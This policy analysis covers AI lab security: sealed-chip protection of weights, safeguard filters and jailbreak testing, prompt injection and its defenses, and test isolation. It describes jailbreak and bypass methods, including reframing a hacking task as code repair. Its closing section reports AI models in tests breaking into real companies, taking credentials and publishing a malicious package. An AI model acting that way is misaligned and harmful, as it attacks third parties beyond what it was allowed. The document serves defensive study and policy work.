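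It is less clear how many labs limit how much data can leave. *Closing the AI Security Gap* finds some evidence that OpenAI may be taking similar steps, though it has published less detail, and Bengio and colleagues report that some developers have made no public security commitments at all. A lab that adopts a limit makes its own weights harder to steal and learns where its data goes, even if no other lab does the same. It may need the protection more over time. Anthropic expects weight theft to become more attractive as labs make it harder to copy their models through distillation.

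## Security strong enough to stop states, and why no lab adopts it alone

An outbound limit only slows a thief who has already reached a readable copy of the weights. A stronger measure would keep every readable copy inside sealed hardware. Labs can encrypt weights in storage and in transit, but a chip has to decrypt them to run the model, and anyone who controls the machine at that moment may be able to copy them. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this with hardware that keeps data sealed during processing, even from the machine's operator.

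SL5, the security level that RAND designed to withstand the top state operations, would require labs to decrypt model weights only inside sealed chips. It would also require vetted staff, trusted suppliers and specially built facilities. The best-known warnings about the cost of state-proof security are about SL5 as a whole, so they overstate what the chips alone would cost.

### How sealed chips protect the weights

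Suppose a lab wants to run its model on a chip in a rented data centre. The chip's maker has built in a secret key that never leaves the chip. When the chip starts up, it computes a fingerprint of the software it will run and signs the fingerprint with this key. The lab's server checks the signature, which shows that the chip is genuine, and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved software. Engineers call this exchange remote attestation. If both checks pass, the server sends the key that unlocks the model's weights, encrypted so that only this chip can read it.

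The weights then stay encrypted as they pass through the rest of the machine, including its main processor and operating system. The chip decrypts them internally, runs the model and encrypts its results before sending them out. A large model runs across many chips, so the chips also have to check each other's identity and encrypt the traffic between them.

Sealed chips would block many routes to the weights at once. A hacker who takes over the operating system, a dishonest administrator at the cloud provider, and a spy who taps the building's cables would all get scrambled data. The chips would also protect the servers that answer customers' requests, which a rule requiring a second person's approval can't cover.

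Changing the list of approved software is probably the attacker's best remaining route. If someone adds a program that copies the weights into the model's answers, the chips will run it and the attestation check won't flag it, so a lab would still want two people to approve every change to the list.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) also warns that an attacker could combine several approved operations to get data out, and that current chips have no mechanism to prevent this. It cites Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design in which the chip checks the order of its tasks as well as each task. Alternatively, a lab could allow only larger blocks of code that it has verified can't leak data in any combination. That would not require the chip maker's help, but it could make the lab's software harder to write.

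Sealed chips do nothing against jailbreaks or distillation, which both work through the model's normal service. They also don't stop a model from misusing tools the lab has given it.

### What the chips can do today

In May 2024, OpenAI published six measures for securing advanced AI infrastructure. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for advanced AI*, these included trusted computing for AI chips, which would let a lab verify each chip cryptographically and keep the weights encrypted until they are loaded. Maginative's *OpenAI calls for evolution in AI infrastructure security* lists that measure first, followed by stronger isolation between networks and between customers.

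Two years later, specialists still considered it unfinished. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society, who ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among the field's priorities. Some of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to labs. This conflict of interest matters more for the paper's recommendations on testing and auditing than for those on hardware.

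Some of the technology is already on the market. Nvidia's H100 chip has a confidential mode, and Amazon, Intel and AMD offer similar protection on other processors. Microsoft is working with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic, to bring confidential computing to their live services. But Gekker and colleagues describe a substantial gap between demonstrations and production systems. The industry has no common way to verify chips from different makers, and most current work covers running finished models rather than training them, which involves equally sensitive data.

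The available chips also have weaknesses that a state could exploit. Thiergart and colleagues point out that Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips depend on the machine's main processor to isolate memory and verify code, so an attacker who defeats that processor's protection may defeat the AI chip's too. Commercial products also aren't designed to withstand physical attacks on the chip. Chip makers have to build stronger protections into the silicon before they finalize a design, so labs must ask for them years in advance. A small lab probably has little influence over chip makers.

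Sealed hardware could also expose every lab that buys the same chip to the same failure. A chip with a flawed design may still pass the attestation check, and a software update can't always repair a flaw in silicon. Gekker and colleagues note that in current systems, the hardware maker controls the keys by default. Someone who stole those keys might be able to pass off a fake chip as genuine to every lab that trusts the maker.

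### The secure weight module

RAND concluded in 2024 that labs needed more research before they could run models in production and still meet SL5. It recommended developing devices like hardware security modules, the tamper-resistant boxes that banks use to hold cryptographic keys. A bank's software can use the box to sign a payment but can't read the key. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (Ladish, 2024) compares the idea to the security chip in a modern phone, which stays protected even if a hacker takes over the rest of the phone.

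Gekker and colleagues describe what such a device might look like for AI. Their secure weight module would store the weights and run the entire model inside one sealed unit. It would accept a question and return an answer, with no command for reading out the weights and no operating system to hack. The weights would sit in write-once memory, and fixed circuits would keep them away from the area that handles answers. A separate monitor would raise an alarm if the chip did anything unexpected. Today's best confidential computing, by contrast, relies on dozens of components, and an attacker who compromises any one of them may expose the weights.

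Nobody has built a secure weight module yet. An ordinary hardware security module contains a fairly simple chip, but a secure weight module would need something close to a full AI chip, in a case that a state's engineers couldn't open or spy on. Gekker and colleagues cite estimates from leading firms that tamper resistance of that quality would take 18 months to four years to develop, or until between early 2028 and mid-2030 if counted from the paper's publication in July 2026. Gekker and colleagues expect the complete module to be several years from production.

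Even then, the module would only run finished models, so a lab would need other protection for training. Distillation would also remain possible, and the paper says the module's full benefit depends on limiting it. The paper suggests adding noise to the model's answers or leaving out details that would help someone copy the model, although either could make the service less useful to honest customers.

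### What else SL5 requires

A state that can't break the hardware can still recruit someone who approves the software. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security staff from labs, data centre companies and government, has tried to work out what else a lab would need. Its draft standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, covers only the requirements that take years to prepare. The draft lists as contributors senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, who do not necessarily endorse all of it.

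The draft sorts a lab's employees into five levels according to their access. Every employee completes a disclosure form modelled on the one the US government uses for security clearances, and those in the top two levels also have interviews. More sensitive jobs bring more obligations, such as reporting foreign contacts, giving notice of travel and accepting restrictions after leaving. Only people at the highest level may enter protected areas without an escort, and at least two of them must be there at all times.

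Private companies can't investigate people as thoroughly as a government can, and the draft leaves open whether labs could reach SL5 without government help. Using the government's own clearance system would be difficult too. In a talk the year before (*Security*, 2025), Thiergart called US clearances too slow for the AI industry, which employs many people who are not US citizens. She also thought that dividing up information as strictly as most secret US programmes do would cause a prohibitive loss of productivity at labs.

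The software rules would change how researchers work. The draft allows only tested and signed code to run on machines with direct access to the weights, and it bans interactive coding there. A researcher who can now spot and fix an error within a minute would have to submit each new version for testing. AI-written experiments could run more freely, but only in confined environments away from the weights.

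Labs would also have to inspect hardware for tampering and counterfeit parts, and screen all outside data for hidden attacks on their models. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the best available screening methods are not good enough against sophisticated attackers. Replacing outside software with a lab's own programs wouldn't necessarily help, because popular software has had many more users to find its flaws.

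The protected buildings would have continuous walls, floors and ceilings with radio shielding, normally no windows, and entrances with two interlocking doors. Wireless devices would be banned. Racks holding the most sensitive machines would have to weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, a ten-billion-fold reduction in power, so that nobody could learn secrets from the signals the chips give off.

A lab may find the network rules harder to accept than the buildings. Each cluster of machines that holds weights would have to fit in a single facility, and any transfer too large for the outbound limit would travel on encrypted drives. This might make it impossible to train one model across several sites. The draft mentions a speculative workaround in which couriers carry updates between the sites once a day.

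The SL5 network would also have no connection to the outside world. The draft designs it for developing, training and internally using models, with no provision for a public chatbot. Thiergart had asked in 2025 whether a lab could serve customers at SL5. The draft's main use case is a lab that has nearly automated its own research and gets more value from using its best model than from selling access to it. Until a lab reaches that point, it would have to keep its best model off the market to adopt this design, unless something like the secure weight module let it serve customers safely.

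### Where labs stand, and how long SL5 would take

The published estimates of labs' security levels are informal judgements by people who know the industry. In February 2024, Ladish, who had worked on Anthropic's security team until 2022, guessed that most labs were between SL2 and SL3. In May 2025, Thiergart thought most were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4 and some much further behind. By 2026, *Closing the AI Security Gap* put frontier labs at roughly SL3 and identified some SL4 measures at Anthropic, including a rule that its computers run only approved programs.

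If these estimates are comparable, labs have gained at most about one level in two years. The estimates could easily be off by half a level, because a lab may meet most of a level's requirements and still miss an important one. All three put labs well below the level needed to keep out a determined state. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* predicts that, without a change of course, labs will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5.

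The similar estimates of timing are weak evidence that the dates are realistic, because they all build on RAND's work and two of them are goals that depend on people starting soon. Ladish repeated RAND's figure of up to five years for some of the necessary research, which would run until early 2029, but said he didn't know enough to judge it. Thiergart and colleagues want labs to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort lasting two to three years. If tamper-resistant hardware takes the full four years, it will miss Thiergart and colleagues' deadline.

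There is even less agreement on cost. Ladish guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's total budget, but stressed that this estimate was not well calibrated. Nevo estimates that building full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars. He expects the government to own them and private partners to help run them, so his figure is not what one lab would pay. He also doesn't separate the cost of security from that of an ordinary data centre of the same size.

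Both figures could be right. Suppose the facilities cost $30 billion, last five years and serve three labs. Each lab's share would be $2 billion a year, which is a third of a $6 billion budget but only 7% of a $30 billion one. Neither figure includes lost research time. IAPS's *After Mythos* recommends that the US government and industry start with a small pilot that runs models under advanced security, partly to find out how much it costs.

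Small labs may also have too few staff for strong security. Painter (2025), in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, notes that some companies have reached the frontier with fewer than 30 employees. One person told him that meeting strong security requirements might mean stopping all other work and putting the whole team on security.

A lab could apply this level of security to only some of its models. *Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes stronger security for internal models that are more dangerous than the lab's best public model, such as versions without safeguards. Fewer people need those models and no customers depend on them, so the lab would lose less than if it secured every model this way.

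### The argument from competition

Strong security costs a lab money and slows down its research. Rivals that don't adopt it can release better models sooner and attract the lab's customers and staff. Ladish calls this a "tragedy of the commons", because the labs that spend most on protecting everyone put themselves at a disadvantage. He thinks companies have enough reason to reach SL3, and sometimes SL4, but are very unlikely to reach SL5 without government involvement.

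Nevo adds that a lab bears only a fraction of the harm from a successful attack. For example, if a foreign state planted a hidden flaw in a model to exploit during a war, the lab's profits would not suffer in peacetime. So a lab might spend too little on security even if it had no competitors. RAND studied security rules in other dangerous industries, including nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and found that the bodies overseeing them had introduced the rules because they believed market forces were not enough.

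The labs' policies have contained versions of this argument. In 2025, Google DeepMind said in its safety policy that its measures were recommendations for the whole industry, and that adopting them might depend on whether other organizations did the same. OpenAI's policy allowed it to relax its safeguards if a rival released a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that OpenAI said so publicly, did not meaningfully increase the overall risk and remained more protective than the rival. These clauses could be a sensible response to a reckless competitor, but they also mean that one lab's lax safeguards can weaken security at several others.

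Sealed chips may be an exception. Gekker and colleagues describe confidential computing as a chance for a "race to the top", because customers in regulated industries want proof that the AI provider can't read their data. The hardware that provides this proof can also help protect the weights. A lab that adopts it alone might therefore gain customers, whereas few would pay more for a windowless data centre.

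### A game with two labs

A simple game shows when competition prevents labs from adopting strong security. If neither of two equal labs adopts it, each earns, say, $10 billion a year minus L, the amount a lab without strong security expects to lose to theft. If both adopt it, each earns $8 billion, because security costs money and slows them down equally. If only one adopts it, that lab falls behind and earns $5 billion, while its rival takes some of its business and earns $13 billion minus L.

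| | Lab B secures | Lab B does not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Lab A secures** | A gets 8, B gets 8 | A gets 5, B gets 13 − L |
| **Lab A does not** | A gets 13 − L, B gets 5 | A gets 10 − L, B gets 10 − L |

Suppose L is 3. Each lab gets 7 if neither adopts the security and 8 if both do. But a lab that adopts it alone gets only 5, and a lab that goes without it while its rival adopts it gets 10. Each lab therefore does better without the security whatever the other does, so neither adopts it and both get 7.

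The outcome depends on how large L is:

- Below 2, the labs prefer to stay unsecured even if they could make a binding agreement, because 10 − L is more than 8.
- Between 2 and 5, both want security for everyone, but neither will adopt it alone.
- Above 5, each lab adopts security whatever its rival does.

When L is above 5, the labs need no outside remedy. Between 2 and 5, they need an agreement they can enforce, since each gains by breaking a promise. Below 2, they have no reason to agree, and only a law would make them adopt strong security. The law could still be justified, because L includes only the lab's own losses. If each theft causes a loss of 1 to the lab and 20 to everyone else, the two labs will go without strong security and the rest of the world will lose 40.

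The range of L in which labs are stuck gets smaller if security brings in customers. Suppose the only secure lab earns 7 instead of 5, and its rival earns 11 minus L instead of 13 minus L. Each lab will then adopt security even if its rival does not, once L is above 3. A government subsidy could have the same effect. Thiergart has suggested, for example, giving labs cheaper electricity if they reach a certain security level.

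The game also assumes that one lab's security does not affect the other's chance of being robbed. Suppose a single thief robs one unprotected lab, which loses 6. If neither lab is secure, each has a 50% chance of being robbed and expects to earn 7. Once one lab secures itself, the other would earn 8 by doing the same, or 13 − 6 = 7 by staying unprotected, because the thief would be certain to rob it. It therefore prefers to secure itself, and a lab that foresees this can safely move first. An agreement would then hold without enforcement, because neither lab gains by breaking it. The assumption that only one lab is robbed is more plausible for criminals who want any good model than for a state, which may be able to rob both.

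Timing is another problem, because L will probably rise as models become more valuable, and SL5 takes years to build. Suppose L starts at 1.25 and doubles every year. It reaches 5 after two years, and a lab has no reason to start on its own before then. If the work takes three more years, L will be 40 when the defences are ready. If the lab could activate them within six months, L would be only about 7. This is the best argument for developing the facilities and hardware now and deciding later whether to use them, as Nevo and the SL5 Task Force want to do. Nevo argues that having the option does not in itself slow AI progress, although someone still has to pay for it.

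### What the labs did in 2026

Anthropic's rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 fits the competition argument. The policy links the company's safeguards to how dangerous its models are. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for every lab, and drops an earlier pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. A lab whose losses put it in the middle range of the game would do much the same, adopting the measures it can sustain alone and calling on every lab to adopt the rest.

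The pauses later that year are harder to reconcile with the argument. In August, SecurityWeek reported that OpenAI had put its largest planned training run on hold and had paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks on models it planned to release. This followed its models' attack on Hugging Face and internal tests suggesting that its next model, Astra, might reach the company's highest category of cyber danger. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, and OpenAI announced a broader pause in September. Neither company made its pause conditional on its rivals stopping too.

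These decisions disprove the simplest version of the argument, that competition prevents a lab from doing anything costly alone. They still fit the game if the companies expected to lose more than 5 by carrying on. A lab whose model has just attacked another company faces investigations, lawsuits and alarmed customers, so another attack could be very costly.

The lab might lose much less from a theft. A stolen model may never be discovered, and most of the harm it causes would fall on other people. The pauses therefore show that labs will give up a lot to prevent their models from acting without authorization, but they are weaker evidence that labs would do the same to keep a state from stealing the weights. The pauses were also short. Two weeks is about 4% of a year, whereas a lab at SL5 would work under its restrictions all year.

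Anthropic and OpenAI also showed in September that a lab can move first and persuade a rival to follow. Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company without waiting for other labs, and OpenAI pledged to match it. Embedded evaluators cost far less than SL5, and OpenAI's pledge doesn't guarantee that it will give them enough access. But if the evaluators could also inspect security, each lab could better tell whether its rival was keeping a promise to protect its weights.

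## Filtering what goes into and comes out of a model

Labs mainly rely on safeguard filters to stop customers from misusing models, which sealed chips can't do. These filters check a model's inputs or outputs and block dangerous ones. According to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (Stein-Perlman, 2025), by August 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI (now SpaceXAI) were all relying on filters to keep their best models from helping extremists make biological weapons, and on security to prevent theft of the weights.

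### From a request to an answer

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to purify a restricted chemical. An input filter scores how likely the request is to be harmful. If the score is above a set threshold, the service refuses. Otherwise the model starts writing, and an output filter rescores the answer after every token. If that score crosses the threshold, the service cuts the answer off.

Training a model to refuse, unlike filtering, changes the model's weights. The lab shows the model examples of requests to decline, or rewards it for declining them. The Frontier Model Forum points out that this training changes the model's behaviour without removing the information it has learned, and that further training on a few dozen harmful examples can undo it. A filter is separate software, so it can still block an answer after a user has got around the model's refusal training, and the lab can update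 it without retraining the model. But most filters are language models too, so clever wording can also get past them.

Anthropic trains its filters from a "constitution", a written list of allowed and forbidden topics. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives explaining high-school chemistry as an example of an allowed topic and purifying restricted chemicals as an example of a forbidden one. A language model writes questions and answers on each topic. Software then translates, rewords and disguises them so that the filter learns to recognize the same content in many forms. Without the allowed topics, the filter would block too many harmless questions about chemistry.

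The first version checked requests and answers separately. An answer can look harmless until it is read alongside the question, so Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the two filters with one that reads both together. This took 50% more computing. To reduce that, they put a probe in front of the filter. The probe is a simple formula applied to the numbers a model computes while it writes, so it adds almost no work. In a month-long trial on live traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the full filter, and a combination of the two scores decided the outcome. The probe can be oversensitive because a false alarm only leads to a second check.

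### What testing has found

Anthropic's testers looked for universal jailbreaks, single methods that get a model to answer most of the dangerous questions in a field. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a model protected by prototype filters and offered up to $15,000 for a method that worked on ten questions about weapons. In more than 3,000 hours, nobody got all ten answered in at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. However, the protected model also refused far too many harmless requests. With a more practical version of the filters, the model refused over 95% of the jailbreaks in an automated test, compared with 14% without filters. That version raised refusals on live traffic by 0.38 percentage points and needed 23.7% more computing than the model alone.

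Cunningham and colleagues reported better results in January 2026. Testers spent about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts on the new system and found one serious weakness, meaning an attack that worked on more than five of eight questions. Finding it took 30 hours. The system refused only 0.05% of live requests, including correct refusals, and used about 3.5% as much computing as the older filters.

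One success in 198,000 attempts is not enough evidence that this system is stronger than its predecessor. Testers had found 13 serious weaknesses in the older filters in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, they would find about 3.7 in 198,000 attempts on average, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Including the two intermediate designs gives better evidence. Testers found eight serious weaknesses in the three newer designs in about 993,000 attempts, less than half the old rate. However, experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for one of the intermediate designs, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

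Anthropic ran all of these tests on its own filters. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models from several companies. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. The institute's experts needed ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first system and over seven hours in the second. AISI found that more capable models were hardly any more resistant to attack, and that the strength of a model's safeguards depended mostly on how much effort the company had put into them.

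A test from July 2026 shows how much that effort varies. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tried 1,500 jailbreaks on the best models from four labs. They assembled 1,000 at random from known techniques, and an experienced tester designed the other 500. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five fields, such as explosives or hacking.

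| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Among 500 designed by an expert | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | None found |

The results cover each lab's safeguards as a whole, so they don't show how much of the difference is due to filters. The jailbreaks were also fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker can adjust an attack after seeing how the model responds. The two zeros therefore show only that these models resist common, low-effort attacks. The high counts are harder to excuse, because the researchers say labs could prevent these failures with publicly described methods that competitors already use.

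### Why filters have not ended jailbreaks

Attackers can phrase a request in an unlimited number of ways, and a lab can train a filter on only some of them. They can also change their approach after every failure, while the filter stays the same until the lab updates it. By the end of 2025, AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, and *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) concluded that a well-resourced attacker could still evade Anthropic's deployed filters with little loss in answer quality.

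An imperfect filter can still make a dangerous project much harder. Someone without scientific training would need many detailed answers to build a weapon, and couldn't easily tell a wrong answer from a right one. Suppose they need 20 answers and the filter blocks 95% of their requests. On average, they would have to make 400 requests, of which 380 would be blocked. If the lab closes an account after ten blocked requests, they would go through 38 accounts. The Forum describes responses that escalate from blocking an answer to human review and, in severe cases, contacting the police.

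A universal jailbreak removes most of this protection. The same person now needs only about 20 requests, and few of them trigger a block that could alert the lab. This is the worst way for a filter to fail, because the traffic looks ordinary and the lab may conclude that the filter is working.

Filters can also fail because of bugs in the software around them. One of Sharma and colleagues' testers seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a bug that let through up to 128 tokens after the filter had flagged an answer. Filters can also be left off, and The Next Web reported in 2026 that Anthropic had run 133 million contractor chats without its bioweapon filters on.

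### Why prompt injection is harder

Jailbreaks come from a model's user, but prompt injection usually comes from a third party who hides instructions in a web page, email or document that the model will read. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a warning by David C that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025, gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains hidden text telling a recruiter's AI system to approve it for interview.

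Databases once had a similar problem. Websites pasted whatever a visitor typed into a command in SQL, a language for querying databases, so a visitor could type text that the database would run as part of the command. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries. The website sends the database a command with a blank in it, and the database treats whatever fills the blank as data, even if it looks like a command. David C writes that these attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare.

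A language model has no equivalent of the blank. It receives the recruiter's instructions and the applicant's CV as one stream of tokens and predicts what comes next. A lab can mark the CV as data and train the model to ignore instructions inside it, which makes an attack less likely to work but doesn't rule it out. David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection. He also warns against filters that look for known attack phrases, because an attacker can reword the phrases endlessly.

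Prompt injection is also harder to filter than weapons information. Instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous whoever asks for them, but "Forward the latest invoices to this address" is a normal request from a user and an attack if it came from a stranger's email. A filter for prompt injection therefore has to take into account who wrote the sentence as well as what it means.

In *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, the labs' own industry body, describes research on prompt injection as still maturing and advises developers not to rely on detection alone. It recommends limits outside the model that no input text can override, such as restrictions on which tools an agent can use.

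One such limit is simple enough to count as a single measure. The brief discusses a proposal that no agent should be able to access private data, read untrusted material and send messages to the outside world all at once, because an agent with all three abilities can leak private information to an attacker. An email assistant normally has all three, so a stranger could email it instructions to collect sensitive messages and forward them. If the assistant can write only to approved addresses, the stranger can't receive the messages directly, even if the hidden instructions fool the model.

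Another approach, CaMeL, turns the user's request into a small program in a restricted language. Separate software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and blocks any step that breaks the rules. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize a report and send the summary to a colleague. Hidden text in the report might distort the summary, but it can't add a step that sends the user's files to someone else.

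Restrictions like these make agents less useful, since people want an assistant that can read a message from a stranger and reply to it. Developers can instead require the user to approve risky actions, but the Forum worries that people will click through the prompts without reading them. A lab can set safe defaults for its own products, but a business that builds an agent on the lab's model decides which data and tools to connect.

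### The cost of blocking legitimate requests

Even a very accurate filter will block far more legitimate requests than harmful ones, because harmful requests are so rare. Suppose a service receives a billion requests a day and one in a million is harmful. A filter that catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the others stops

1,000 × 95% = 950 harmful requests, and

999,999,000 × 0.1% ≈ 1,000,000 legitimate ones.

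The filter blocks about 1,050 legitimate requests for every harmful one it stops. The numbers would be equal only if it wrongly blocked about one in a million legitimate requests. Even if it wrongly blocked only 0.05% of them, the total refusal rate that Cunningham and colleagues measured, it would turn away about half a million a day.

Wrongly blocking a million requests a day may be acceptable. If each blocked request wastes ten cents' worth of the user's time, the total is $100,000 a day, or about $105 for each harmful request stopped. That cost is low if some of the harmful requests would have helped someone build a biological weapon, but high if most were for things the user could easily have found elsewhere.

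The cost of stopping each additional harmful request rises steeply as the filter gets stricter. Suppose the lab lowers the threshold so that the filter catches 99% of harmful requests but wrongly blocks 0.5% of legitimate ones. It would stop 40 more harmful requests a day and block four million more legitimate ones. At ten cents per legitimate request blocked, each additional harmful request stopped costs $10,000.

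Wrongful blocks affect some users more than others. Someone who sends 20 requests a day at the 0.1% rate will be wrongly blocked about once every 50 days and may hardly notice. A biologist whose questions resemble the forbidden ones might have 5% of her requests blocked, or one a day. If a rival's model answers them, she has good reason to switch, and her employer may too. As with protection against theft, the lab bears the cost while most of the benefit goes to other people, so it has an incentive to choose a looser filter than would be best for the public.

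Timm and colleagues warn that a terrorist refused by one model could also "shop around" for another. If the 40 additional attackers stopped by the strict filter all get their answers from a rival, the lab has inconvenienced four million users for nothing. Stein-Perlman noted in 2025 that Anthropic's safety policy at the time had a clause like OpenAI's, allowing weaker safeguards if a rival went without them.

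Governments can push labs toward stricter filters. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 as a public version of Mythos with its hacking skills restricted. According to Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*, Amazon found that it could get around the restrictions by presenting a security exercise as ordinary code repair. The US government responded with export restrictions, and Fable 5 was unavailable for three weeks. Techzine considered the bypass minor because weaker models, including one that anyone can download, could find the same flaws. Anthropic then brought Fable 5 back with stricter filters that also block some clearly harmless work. A lab that has lost three weeks of sales might well accept blocking such work to avoid losing more.

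Labs can reduce the conflict by using different filters for different customers. The Forum suggests, for instance, that a lab could give verified medical researchers a model with fewer restrictions on discussing pathogens. It could then be stricter with everyone else while still serving the biologist. But the lab would have to check identities carefully, and each exempted account would become more valuable to steal.

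### A shared filter or a shared test

If every lab used the same good filter, neither customers nor attackers would gain much by switching labs. Small labs could also avoid the work of building their own. Some of the technology is already available. Google has released ShieldGemma and Meta has released Llama Guard, both filter models that other developers can adapt.

For misuse, it matters less than it seems that one bypass of a shared filter would work at every lab, because an attacker usually needs only one model. Suppose four labs have equally capable models and separate filters, and an attacker has a 10% chance of getting past each one, independently. The chance of getting past at least one is about 34%, compared with 10% for a single shared filter of the same quality. Separate filters at different labs do not add layers of defence, since the attacker only has to get through one lab's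 filter.

A shared filter would attract more attackers, because defeating it would expose four models instead of one. In this example, sharing is still better unless the attackers' extra effort raises the chance of a bypass above 34%. That could happen if the filter's weights leaked or the developer published them, because attackers could then practise on a private copy without any lab noticing. A failure would also be more disruptive. If one lab's filter fails, the lab can suspend its model and customers can use another, but if a shared filter fails, every lab might have to suspend its models at once.

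Labs could keep some of the benefits of both approaches by adding their own checks to a shared filter. Cunningham and colleagues found that the errors of a probe and a separate filter were less correlated than those of two separate filters, and that the probe and filter together stopped more attacks than the two filters did. Developers generally have to retrain a probe for each new model, so labs that shared a filter would still have different probes.

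A shared test is easier to adopt than a shared filter, because it lets each lab choose how to pass. Timm and colleagues have proposed a minimum standard based on their jailbreaks. They say a model that fails is certainly behind the state of the art, while one that passes may still be insecure. A lab could train its filter to recognize the jailbreaks in a fixed test but still be vulnerable to others. The researchers can make this harder by testing new combinations of their 67 techniques, which number more than 100 million. But the test currently leaves out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which are the most likely to defeat the stronger labs' filters.

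The test also shows that a single overall score can hide differences between fields. Ten of an expert's jailbreaks were universal for biology on Grok 4.3, but none were on its successor, Grok 4.5. In the other four fields, the newer model did the same or worse. Under a standard that covered only biological weapons, the newer model would have looked like a clear success.

Labs also need to agree on how serious a jailbreak is. The Forum has drafted a scale for jailbreaks that help with hacking, which Tom's Hardware describes in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. The draft rates each jailbreak from zero to three on how much it adds to what an attacker could already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the draft before then. A common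 scale could help labs decide which jailbreaks to report to each other, and might have made it easier to judge whether the Fable 5 bypass justified withdrawing the model.

### Stolen and published weights

A filter does nothing once someone has stolen the weights, because the thief can run the model without it. A lab that spends heavily on filters but guards its weights poorly has therefore protected against only one way of misusing its model.

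The same applies to models whose developers publish the weights. These developers can filter their own chatbots, but anyone who downloads the model can leave the filter out. AISI has seen early evidence that removing certain harmful material from the training data can keep a model from learning dangerous skills. That protection would remain in a downloaded copy, but it is unclear how well it works. The Forum notes that much of this knowledge is also useful for medicine and for defending computer networks, and that a user can supply the missing information later.

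AISI argues that filters on the most capable models are still worth having because they give governments and companies time to prepare, for example by fixing software flaws that such models could exploit. The cost of building a model with a given ability falls quickly, so a dangerous skill that only a few labs' models have today will eventually be available in models without safeguards. Until then, filters can keep most people from using the skill.

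## Isolating models during training and testing

Labs often turn off their safeguard filters to test how well a model can hack, because the filters could block its attempts and hide what it can do. Their main protection is then test isolation, which means keeping a model away from the internet and real systems during training or evaluation. In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all got into other organizations' computers during tests, which made isolation look like the obvious measure for every lab to adopt.

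Isolation addresses unauthorized actions by the model, but not jailbreaks or distillation. It is as useful to a lab that publishes its weights as to one that keeps them private, because it protects other people from the model before release.

### Tests with an open internet connection

In a capture-the-flag exercise, a common test of hacking skill, evaluators set up the computers of a fictional company, hide a piece of text on them and ask the model to break in and find it. The exercise is safe only if the model can't reach anyone else's computers.

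Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models reached the internet during cybersecurity tests and broke into the systems of three organizations. According to Willison (2026), who quotes the report, these cases involved six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed. The prompt described the test environment as a simulation without internet access, but the machines, hosted by an outside evaluator, were online.

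According to Tech Trenches' *How Four AI Labs Breached Nine Real Companies*, the fictional target in four of the six runs shared its name with a real web address. Claude took credentials from the real company and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. In the remaining run, an unreleased model broke into an application, worked out that it was real and stopped.

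Two of the organizations Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the intrusion, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*. Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January 2026, in transcripts its first search had missed.

OpenAI, Meta and Google had similar cases. On 4 August, OpenAI disclosed that a model had attacked a real website whose address matched that of a fictional target. Meta's case became public a day later. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agents aren’t flukes, they’re patterns* points out that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had been rated no higher than moderate for cyber risk when it broke into a company's systems, so a reassuring rating is a poor reason to relax isolation. In September, Google disclosed that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May. Gemini guessed passwords for one and used credentials from a public code repository for the other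 two, according to AI Central's *The Tireless Threat*.

All these cases lacked the same control, a block on outgoing connections. Tech Trenches counts nine affected organizations and notes that the models mostly exploited ordinary flaws, such as weak passwords.

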